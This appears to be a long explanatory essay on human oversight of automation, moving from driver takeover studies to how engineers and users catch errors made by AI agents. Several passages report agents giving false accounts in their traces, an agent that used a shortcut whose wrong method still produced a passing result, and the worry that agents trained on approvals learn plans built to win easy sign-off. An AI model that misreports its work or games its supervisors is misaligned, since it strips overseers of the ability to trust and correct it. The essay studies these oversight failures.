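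These drivers had only 2.2 seconds to respond. FAAC puts an average driver's reaction time at 0.75 to 1 second, which leaves at most about a second and a half to move the hands to the wheel and steer back. A driver could have crashed even without waiting for the car to act, so the 53% is poor evidence for an expectation mismatch, and it can't be compared directly with the 28% on the test track. It shows what can happen when people acknowledge a warning, take their hands off the wheel anyway and then have to respond almost at once.

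### From one staged failure to everyday supervision

The test conditions may have made the Volvo drivers either more or less careful than they would be on a road. They knew they were in a study, and two members of the research team sat in the car, one of them ready to take over. Some drivers said afterwards that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. The drivers also worked for the manufacturer, so they may have trusted the car more than other people would. But drivers who know that researchers are watching probably look at the road more than they do on a dull commute.

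Even without these problems, 21 crashes among 76 drivers are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Most drivers met only one obstacle, so the experiments cannot show whether a minority would crash nearly every time or nearly everyone would crash occasionally. A company choosing supervisors could try to identify a minority who rarely respond, but it would need to change the job if nearly everyone sometimes failed to respond.

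Only the drivers in the second experiment faced two failures. Halfway through, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag, so the first failure had not prepared everyone for the second. Some drivers may even have learned from the first that they did not need to intervene, because the car eventually returned to its lane by itself whenever the driver did nothing. A company that demonstrates an agent's failures to supervisors should therefore let them see the agent continue the mistake until someone stops it.

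Victor and colleagues also had no group that drove manually towards the obstacle, so automation may not have caused all the crashes. But other experiments suggest that people respond more slowly when supervising a car than when driving it. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first manoeuvre later, and with a smaller safety margin, when supervising than when driving. In the Delft experiment, 12 students had the same laptop task while driving without automation, and none hit the tree or the motorcycle.

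Half an hour is also a short time to develop trust in a machine, whereas regular users of such cars have months. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey in which 53% of people who used Cadillac's Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. These figures are based on what drivers said, not on observed behaviour, and the differences between systems may partly reflect who buys each car. But they make it unlikely that false expectations about a system disappear with ordinary use.

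An engineer supervising an agent often has more than three seconds to respond and can pause the agent if she is unsure, so a short delay is much less dangerous. The extra time doesn't help if she never realizes that the decision is hers, and a line in a log doesn't become more noticeable as the deletion approaches. The manager's warning that the agent can make serious mistakes does not specify which ones the agent handles itself. It would be clearer to tell her, "The agent does not compare the tables before it deletes the database. It will go ahead unless you stop it." The trained drivers show that even a statement like this is not enough when people heard it days earlier, so she should see it again when the agent reaches that step.

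### Letting the person act and the machine watch

Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakably clear to drivers that the automation only assists them. Cabrall and colleagues tried a third approach, in which the human drives and the automation supervises. Of the 91 students in their experiment, 52 drove the car themselves while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and the researchers analysed data from 51 of them. If a driver looked away for too long, the automation steered and slowed the car until the driver looked back at the road. In half of these groups, it took over only if the car was also about to leave its lane or hit something.

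These drivers looked away 54% of the time, about as much as those without automation, whereas students who supervised an automated car looked away 75% of the time. They also seemed far less likely to rely on the machine to avoid an obstacle. Each driver met two obstacles, and Cabrall and colleagues found that drivers with backup failed to notice or try to avoid the obstacle in only 3 of 102 cases. Students who supervised the automation failed to respond in 16 of 52. However, the researchers used steering and braking data to judge whether the supervising students responded, but relied on the experimenter's impression of whether the other drivers were trying.

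Drivers with backup hit the obstacle in 45 of the 102 cases. In 19 of these, the driver tried to avoid it but could not regain control from the automation, which the researchers had programmed to drive into the obstacles as if it had not detected them. In another 18, the system malfunctioned. Because of a technical error, drivers also had to look at the road for four seconds, instead of the planned two, to regain control, although the motorcycle appeared only about two seconds ahead.

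The reversed design probably kept people driving, but in this form it did not keep them safe. The version that took over less often was more popular, and Cabrall and colleagues consider it no less safe, based on time spent off the road and the drivers' own ratings. But its drivers hit obstacles in 33 of 50 cases, against 12 of 52 for the version that reacted to gaze alone. The gaze-only version slowed the car more, which may have given drivers more time. An earlier experiment, *Adaptive automation*, used a track with no obstacles, so it cannot show whether better engineering would solve the problem.

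Reversing the roles may be easier with software. After the agent has copied the tables, the engineer could delete the old database herself, while a separate program compares the two databases and blocks the deletion if any records are missing. She could not wait for the agent to act, because the old database would stay until she deleted it. She might still rely on the program to catch every mismatch, so she needs to know exactly what it compares. She also needs a way to overrule the program if it blocks a deletion she has good reason to make, which the drivers lacked when they could not get the car to give back control.

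## Taking over after being called back

The engineer doesn't have to remember to check on the agent or watch it all afternoon if something alerts her at the right moment. Suppose a program sends an alert to her phone when the agent starts copying the last table. She leaves her meeting, opens the log and has to take charge of work she hasn't followed since the morning.

Drivers face the same demand in cars with level 3 automation, which drive themselves under limited conditions and let the driver read or watch a film until a takeover request comes. Researchers have timed thousands of people in such takeovers, nearly all in simulators.

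### From the signal to stable control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a takeover into stages. The driver perceives the signal, works out what it means, chooses a response, gets hands and feet back to the controls, and steers or brakes. The driver must then deal with the hazard and return to steady driving, which *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) calls stabilisation. The engineer goes through similar stages. She hears her phone, leaves the meeting, finds a computer, reads the log, decides whether to stop the agent and, if so, presses the button. Then she has to make sure the records are consistent and either restart the agent or finish the job by hand.

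An engineer who is called back has to regain situation awareness before she can make a sensible choice, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), treats these as three levels, each building on the one before. The engineer might see that the agent has copied 57 of 60 tables, understand that the missing three contain this month's orders, and foresee that the agent will soon delete the only complete copy. If she reaches only the first level, she has read the log correctly but doesn't know that anything is wrong.

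A supervisor is out of the loop when she has lost situation awareness or practice because the system has been doing the work. Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995) by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Their awareness depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

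Endsley and Kiris list several possible causes, including lost skills, poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people receive. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who receives a finished route only has to look at it, without relating distances, delays and deadlines to each other as they would to plan it. The task Endsley and Kiris studied is closer to the engineer's than steering a car is, because people had to take back decisions the machine had been making.

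If passive processing is the cause, supervisors should recover faster when they keep doing part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored keeping operators involved through intermediate levels of automation, in which a person and a computer share control of a changing process. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically tested the effect of the degree of automation, and that their results were somewhat mixed. Letting the engineer decide how the agent should resolve each mismatch might keep her better informed than letting the agent resolve them all, but a company can't rely on this.

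### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

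Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives the best evidence about what slows drivers down or speeds them up:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time instead of short | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
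| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Request that drivers could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |

Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over when the risk of collision was high, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over, so a slow takeover is not always a sign of a poor driver.

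Drivers took over about a second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the published times come from people who had just practiced. A supervisor who has to take over only twice a year will probably be slower.

Takeover times measured in real cars can also differ from those in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. The simulator results are therefore a better guide to what makes drivers slower than to how many seconds a driver will need on the road.

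### Quick responses and good ones

Many experiments measure takeover time up to the moment when the driver has turned the wheel by more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10%. A driver can do either without knowing what prompted the warning. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people watched videos of traffic and then reproduced the scene. They needed at least seven seconds to estimate its basic layout, and their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. In a review of 25 takeover studies, drivers typically took over after about three seconds, so many of them must have acted before they understood the situation.

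Drivers take over less safely when they are hurried. Gruden and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reacted fastest when they had three seconds' warning, but most safely and with the least effort when they had seven. Other studies in the 2019 meta-analysis found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered too hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a short takeover time may be a sign of danger.

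*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) reports the time to first response separately from the time to resume control. Thirty people watched videos on a tablet while a simulated car followed another at 80 km/h. When alerted to take over, they had to press a button to switch to manual driving. In 540 takeovers, they pressed it after 3.1 seconds on average and never later than 5.6 seconds. They then took another 3.9 seconds on average to steer or use a pedal, though this ranged from almost nothing to 21.2 seconds.

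Some of the long intervals reflect a lack of urgency rather than confusion. The second interval averaged 5.3 seconds when the car ahead kept a steady speed and 2.7 seconds when it braked hard. But a system that recorded only the button press would have counted every driver as back in control within six seconds. Likewise, an engineer who taps "acknowledge" on her phone has shown only that she noticed the alert.

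Drivers need still longer to drive steadily. Using data from two simulator experiments, Gruden and colleagues found that speed and steering settled eight to ten seconds after the takeover, while two signs of stress, heart rate and skin conductance, took longer. In three other studies they cite, drivers said "stable" aloud once they felt fully in control, on average after 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another study they cite, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over. Since lead times in this research average about six seconds, many drivers reach the hazard before their driving has settled.

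### The lead time a supervisor needs

Let L be the lead time. The supervisor needs time n to notice the signal, u to understand the situation, d to decide and a to act, including the time until the action takes effect. She succeeds only if

L > n + u + d + a

When steps overlap, as when a driver studies the road while reaching for the wheel, each term includes only the extra time its step adds. Liang and colleagues define the "takeover buffer" as the lead time minus the takeover time. A negative buffer means that the car reached its limit before the driver took over. A positive buffer doesn't mean that the driver avoided the obstacle, because they measure takeover time only up to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

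Suppose the engineer's company sends the alert 12 minutes before the agent can start the deletion. The times in this table are invented:

| Step | Average supervisor | Slow supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 1 min | 5 min |
| Understand the situation | 6 min | 15 min |
| Decide | 2 min | 4 min |
| Act | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 10 min | 25 min |
| Time left out of 12 min | 2 min | −13 min |

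A company that knew only the average would think 12 minutes was enough for a supervisor to take over. The slow supervisor does nothing wrong, but her phone is in her bag, and she wants to be sure because she has never seen three of the tables before. The old database is gone 13 minutes before she can stop the agent.

Takeover times can vary widely. In one experiment in the 2019 meta-analysis, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 41% of takeovers would take longer than the average, and one in a hundred would take longer than about 51 seconds. A lead time equal to the average would therefore be too short for about two in five takeovers if drivers kept the same pace. They would probably have hurried if they had had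 less time, so these figures don't show how quickly they could have taken over.

It makes more sense to decide how often a takeover may fail and then choose the lead time accordingly. If a company accepts a failure in a share ε of cases, it needs an L for which

P(n + u + d + a > L) ≤ ε

The company should estimate L by timing whole takeovers. Adding up the slowest times for each step will usually overestimate L, because few people are slow at everything on the same occasion. The company must also count the people who never respond. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies left drivers who never responded out of their averages, although collisions depend on the extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They therefore decline to derive a safe lead time from their results.

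Other researchers recommend lead times, and those that Liang and colleagues list range from 5 to 15 seconds. Experimenters often use seven seconds, although the study that popularised this figure found that drivers still knew little about the situation at that point. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed lead time will suit every driver and situation, and that cars should adapt it to both.

Drivers who get more warning use only part of the extra time before taking over. In one experiment, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds of warning took over after an average of 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds. With 12 more seconds of warning, they responded only about one second later, which left the rest of the extra time for dealing with the hazard.

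### Earlier notice

Liang and colleagues cite research in which very long lead times before a takeover brought little further improvement in safety. They also warn that drivers may look up after an early request, see nothing wrong, and take it for a false alarm. If a driver then decides not to respond, the early request has made the situation more dangerous.

A two-stage warning may avoid this problem by asking for attention first and action later. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had 32 young drivers play Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove along a motorway at 100 km/h. A voice said "attention please" and then, 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds later, "take over please". The second message always came seven seconds before the car would reach an obstacle.

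Drivers were best prepared with the five-second gap. They put their hands on the wheel quickly and, by their own ratings, understood the situation well enough. They took over faster after gaps of five or seven seconds than after three or nine, and considered these gaps more useful. A longer gap also gave drivers more total time, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of gap length and total time. But total time alone doesn't explain why nine seconds worked less well than five. The researchers had expected drivers' attention to drift back to other things if the gap was too long.

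Some drivers took over as soon as they heard the message, and they understood less of the situation. They tended to score high on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest longer gaps for such drivers. A supervisor who rushes to act at the first alert may need to be told that she has time to read.

This experiment had no group with a single warning, but two earlier studies it cites did. In one, drivers with two-stage warnings performed better, understood more and felt less stress. In the other, drivers who were first asked to monitor the road took over faster when the second request came, and had more time left before a possible collision.

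A planned handover gives even more notice. A car's motorway exit can be predicted miles ahead, and Bainbridge's plant operators knew when their shift would begin. In the few studies that tested this, drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for instance because it came at regular intervals. The difference is small, but takeover time doesn't measure the main benefit a supervisor might get, which is the chance to finish other work and read up on the situation first.

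Early notice loses its value if nothing follows it. The students stopped looking for words that never appeared, and an engineer may likewise stop responding to "attention" alerts if most of them are false alarms. An alert with the expected event and time, such as "the agent will finish copying in about 40 minutes", gives her less reason to suspect a false alarm than the word "attention" alone.

A system can also fail to call the driver back. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports track tests of two cars with level 2 automation. Neither car ever prompted the driver to take over, although both gave other warnings in some of the tests. If the system doesn't recognise a hazard, the driver may have no lead time.

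### Waking up to a takeover request

An agent that works overnight may call someone who is asleep. People are slow and confused for a while after waking, a state known as sleep inertia. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) studied this state in 24 people who had slept only about four hours the night before. They lay back in a driving simulator and had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap while the car drove. When an alarm sounded, they had 30 seconds to take over.

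Drivers' performance depended little on how long they had napped, but it did depend on how deeply they were sleeping just before the alarm. Drivers who woke from light sleep took over more slowly than those who were already awake. Drivers who woke from deeper sleep were not measurably slower, but they made more errors once they were driving, which takeover times alone would not show.

The recordings may explain why a person who has just woken can seem ready before she is. After deeper sleep, the drivers' brains still showed the slow activity typical of sleep, while their hearts beat faster than when they had stayed awake. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the stress of having to act at once raised their heart rate. The experiment included only 24 people, and the drive without sleep always came before the drive with sleep, so it is better evidence that this pattern exists than of how large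 it is.

Tomzig and colleagues recommend that nobody should have to wake from deeper sleep to take over, or that the person should at least have enough time to recover first. Aviation guidelines advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. Investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause.

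An on-call engineer woken at three in the morning may need about 15 minutes to become alert before she can start reading the log. This estimate is inferred from pilots, but letting the agent wait until morning is safer than assuming she is alert because she answered the phone.

### Stopping when the machine usually stops

Supervisors may also be slower to stop something when a machine normally does it for them. Psychologists have usually tested response inhibition, the ability to stop an action that has become inappropriate, in people who were solely responsible for stopping. *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025) tested it in people who shared that responsibility with an AI. The AI often stopped the action for them, but participants had been told that it would do so only most of the time. They stopped significantly more slowly under this arrangement,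 even when the AI did not intervene.

The drivers on the Volvo test track waited for the car to act, and this experiment shows a related delay in a much simpler task. It also suggests that knowing the machine is fallible isn't enough to prevent the delay. But the participants had to stop their own action, whereas a supervisor usually has to stop the agent's. The closest parallel is an engineer who has approved 50 requests in a row and is about to approve the next when she notices the word "delete". If she knows that a separate check blocks most dangerous commands, she may be slower to stop herself. The delay would matter little unless the agent started deleting before she could cancel the command.

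### A call about an agent's work

None of these experiments timed a supervisor called back by an AI agent, so applying their results to the engineer is again an inference. The order of the steps and the need to plan for slow responses should be the same, but the measured times don't apply.

Drivers return to a task they have practised for years, and most of what they need to know is visible through the windscreen. The engineer, however, may never have moved a database herself, and much of what matters happened hours ago. If the relevant part of the log has 2,000 words and she reads 200 words a minute, she needs ten minutes before she can begin to judge whether the agent was right. u is then likely to be by far the largest term in the inequality, so a louder alert or a larger stop button would save her very little time.

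The company can shorten that step by sending a brief status report with the alert. The report should list what the agent has changed, what it will do next and when, and what she will be unable to undo once it has done so. A separate program should compile as much of this as possible from the databases, because an agent that has overlooked a half-copied table will also leave it out of its summary. She could also read a short update every hour or make some of the decisions herself, so that she has less to catch up on. The benefit of either is uncertain, because results on intermediate automation are mixed.

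Practice should help too, since drivers improved so much between their first and second takeovers. But they repeated much the same task, and an engineer who has rehearsed a database migration may still be a beginner when the next agent calls her about a payroll system.

Letting the agent wait would help most. A car at 100 km/h keeps moving while its driver thinks, but an agent can often pause before a deletion for as long as the engineer needs, which removes the limit on L. She may still hurry if colleagues are waiting for the new database, so the schedule should include time for her to read. The car in the sleep experiment stopped after 30 seconds without a response. If the engineer never answers, the agent should likewise stay paused, with the old database intact, and the alert should go to a second person.

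## Noticing errors in an AI agent's work

Suppose the agent has finished copying the data to a new database and is waiting for permission to delete the old one. The engineer remembered to look, is alert, and has as much time as she likes. The agent's tests have passed, but she still has to judge whether the new database is correct. It may contain a silent defect, an error that no failed test, alarm or message reveals. For example, the agent may have recorded refunded payments as cancelled. Every table would then have the right number of rows, but some customers' balances would be wrong.

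### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in their programming experiment. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed its checks for the third. The order varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. They had to get the checks to pass before moving on.

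Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In the first round, they fixed only 10 of 36, despite the warning about the checks. The researchers then showed them how their first three solutions had turned out, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35.

Participants usually felt sure of their work even when they had missed a defect. After each task, they rated from one to five how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They answered four or five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed a defect. In the second round, confidence averaged 4.22 when they had fixed the defect and 3.94 when they had not. A manager will therefore learn little by asking a supervisor whether she is sure.

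Asking a supervisor how thoroughly she checked may be a little more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the task in which they fixed the defect. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others, so a manager would have to compare a supervisor's rating with that supervisor's usual rating.

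Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that working slowly helps. Participants were also not typing for 62% of the time when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A company that measures attention by counting keystrokes could mistake its most careful reviewers for idle ones. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs of success.

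### Where the checking broke down

In one task, the agent had to calculate what each club member owed based on approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The faulty code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. If a member was charged $50 and fully refunded, the code gave a total of $50 instead of zero.

Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this error, and neither would a sensible test such as one with a cancelled charge. A participant who didn't spot it in the code had to think of refunds, try a charge with an equal refund, realise that $50 was the wrong answer, and correct the code.

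Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
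| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a lack of extra checking explains few of the missed errors. But in 29 of the 43 cases where they missed an error, they never tested anything specific to the task. For instance, they reran an old example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

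Participants had much more difficulty deciding what to test than understanding the result. They produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 of 71 tasks (49%), recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 (86%), and fixed it in 26 of those 30 (87%). Those 26 fixes cover 37% of all tasks, and the two defects fixed by editing the code bring the total to 39%.

One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this and found the error. Others left the choice of tests to the agent. That can work if the supervisor understands what the agent has tested and what it hasn't. But an agent that leaves refunds out of its code may also leave them out of its tests.

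The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 noticed and fixed code that merged two back-to-back classes into one. The agent made an error in two thirds of the tasks, which may have made participants more suspicious than an engineer whose agent rarely fails. On the other hand, one participant said they checked less because little was at stake.

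### After a failure

Participants recognised 54% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 31%, although they did not check more often. Seeing their earlier results may have taught them where to look, and one said the results had made them suspect a trap. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant saw their results and there was no comparison group. In ordinary work, supervisors may never get such feedback, because the defects they miss may go unnoticed.

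A visible failure seemed to have a shorter effect. When the silent defect came directly after one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a correct task came between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Only six participants had the longer sequence, which is too few to conclude that a failure makes people careful for exactly one task. Overall, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after.

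Another reason for doubt is that participants fixed only 9% of the defects, when they should have gone back to fixing about 39% if the effect of the failure had simply worn off. Either one correct task made them less careful than they had been before any failure, or chance played a large part. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It would be unwise to assume that a failure last week, or even this morning, is still keeping a supervisor alert.

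In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who only thought a given type of agent failure plausible rated it as less noticeable than people who had experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for. However, people can only report failures they noticed, so those with experience may instead have met the more obvious cases.

### Reading the record of what an agent did

Many agents produce a trace, a record of their plans, actions and results, often with screenshots. Traces quickly become long. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a system of five agents that had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 200 words a minute, a supervisor would need 36 minutes to read them all.

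*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such records. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company and used traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent on several tasks at once. When asked to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, participants and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of these, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none arrived at the right answer. In another task, the trace listed three items added to a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the trace. These error rates reflect the agent's ability as well as the supervisors', but the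 shopping cart example shows that a supervisor can read a trace attentively and still be misled by it.

The researchers then tried shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist took almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others. Each type of summary was used for different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the errors were to find.

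Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website but not that it misread the price there.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original trace and four with the improved one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely, and the researchers asked them to take about five minutes per answer. The numbers of answers in this table are worked out from the published averages:

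| | Original trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist saved participants about 40 seconds when they recognised an error, but it did not help them recognise more errors. It also seems to have made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With so few participants, the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to very large.

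The design of the checklist may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. A checklist that an agent writes about its own work would have the same weakness.

Participants leaned towards accepting answers in both conditions, and evidently wanted fairly strong evidence before calling one wrong. With the original trace, they rejected 54% of wrong answers and 8% of correct ones, which corresponds to a criterion c of about 0.64.

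### Right answers from wrong methods

A correct result can also hide an error. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. In one test, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

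The lead researcher could also quickly check a different analysis by looking at a graph of the positions of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check can miss some errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame of video, while the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

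These observations come from one laboratory, so they can't show how often agents take such shortcuts. In the trace studies, people were misled because the process seemed reasonable, but this laboratory had to examine the process to find the error. Whether examining the process helps depends on what the reviewer checks. Reading that the agent "averaged the flies' speeds" is reassuring, but checking how many flies went into the average would have exposed the problem.

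### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

An agent can also go wrong because a web page is designed to mislead. Such designs, known as dark patterns, include boxes ticked in advance, confusingly worded questions and important terms hidden in small print. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people completed eight web tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others. Each task contained one of 16 dark patterns, which the researchers did not mention beforehand. When supervising, participants watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause. They could approve of the agent's actions by letting the recording play on, or disagree by skipping the rest.

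Averaged across the 16 patterns, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. They avoided it more often when supervising on ten patterns, equally often on four and less often on two. With supervision, avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for settings selected in advance but fell from 40% to 25% for pages that forced people to register. Each percentage for a single pattern is uncertain because it comes from only about 11 people.

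Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping was sensible in the experiment, where participants lost nothing by it, but it might be less common among people who really needed the purchase or booking.

Participants noticed slightly fewer manipulations when supervising the agent. They said they had not seen one 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. Several ignored everything on the page except the product the agent had selected, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Thirteen participants also said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, which left them less attention for the page.

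Some of the improvement from 72% to 85% may be due to Operator itself rather than human supervision. The comparison was with people who had no agent, and Operator had avoided more dark patterns than the five other agents in an earlier part of the study. Participants were also watching a recording, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would have stopped a live agent quickly enough.

### What approval rates can show

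Refusal rates, such as the 3% for single actions in Claude Code, reveal little about how well users judge an agent's requests. Let q be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, h the share of those that she does refuse, and f the share of acceptable requests that she refuses needlessly. Her refusal rate is

refusal rate = q × h + (1 − q) × f

Approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well a supervisor notices harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are harmful. A supervisor who refuses exactly those 30 and one who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second stops about one harmful request. If only five requests were harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.5% and so seem less careful by this measure.

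A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. If a supervisor refuses less often over time, she may be losing interest, the agent may have improved, or she may have learned to give clearer instructions. The refusal rate for plans is much higher, at 39%, but this doesn't show that users examine plans more carefully, because participants in the trace studies often changed a plan to suit their preferences rather than to correct an error.

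Interruptions are also ambiguous. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than beginners, which could mean that they are better at spotting problems or that they give it harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

Interviews suggest that many users deliberately choose how closely to check an agent's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that practitioners adjusted their supervision to the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. One felt that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of using it. But users can choose deliberately and still rely on a poor rule. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, although code can pass its tests and still contain defects.

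Mitchell and colleagues call it approval fatigue when repeated requests lead users to stop paying close attention to what they approve. To demonstrate it, researchers would need to show that people recognise a smaller share of harmful requests as the number of requests grows. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers refused a planted dangerous command. This directly measures h, the share of harmful requests that people recognise, so it is far more informative than the 3%. But a low h alone doesn't show fatigue, because people may have judged the requests badly from the beginning.

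Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for other signs that a supervisor may have stopped reviewing, such as spending no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones, or never asking for more information when more is at stake. They also warn that monitoring supervisors this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measurement.

### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

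Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents, and claim that supervising agents damages the abilities needed to supervise them. As these abilities decline, supervisors rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and approve requests more readily.

They then extend Bainbridge's argument to how agents are trained. Developers may treat approvals as evidence of good work and use them to train the next version of the agent. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to read, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified plans, which make careless approval even more likely.

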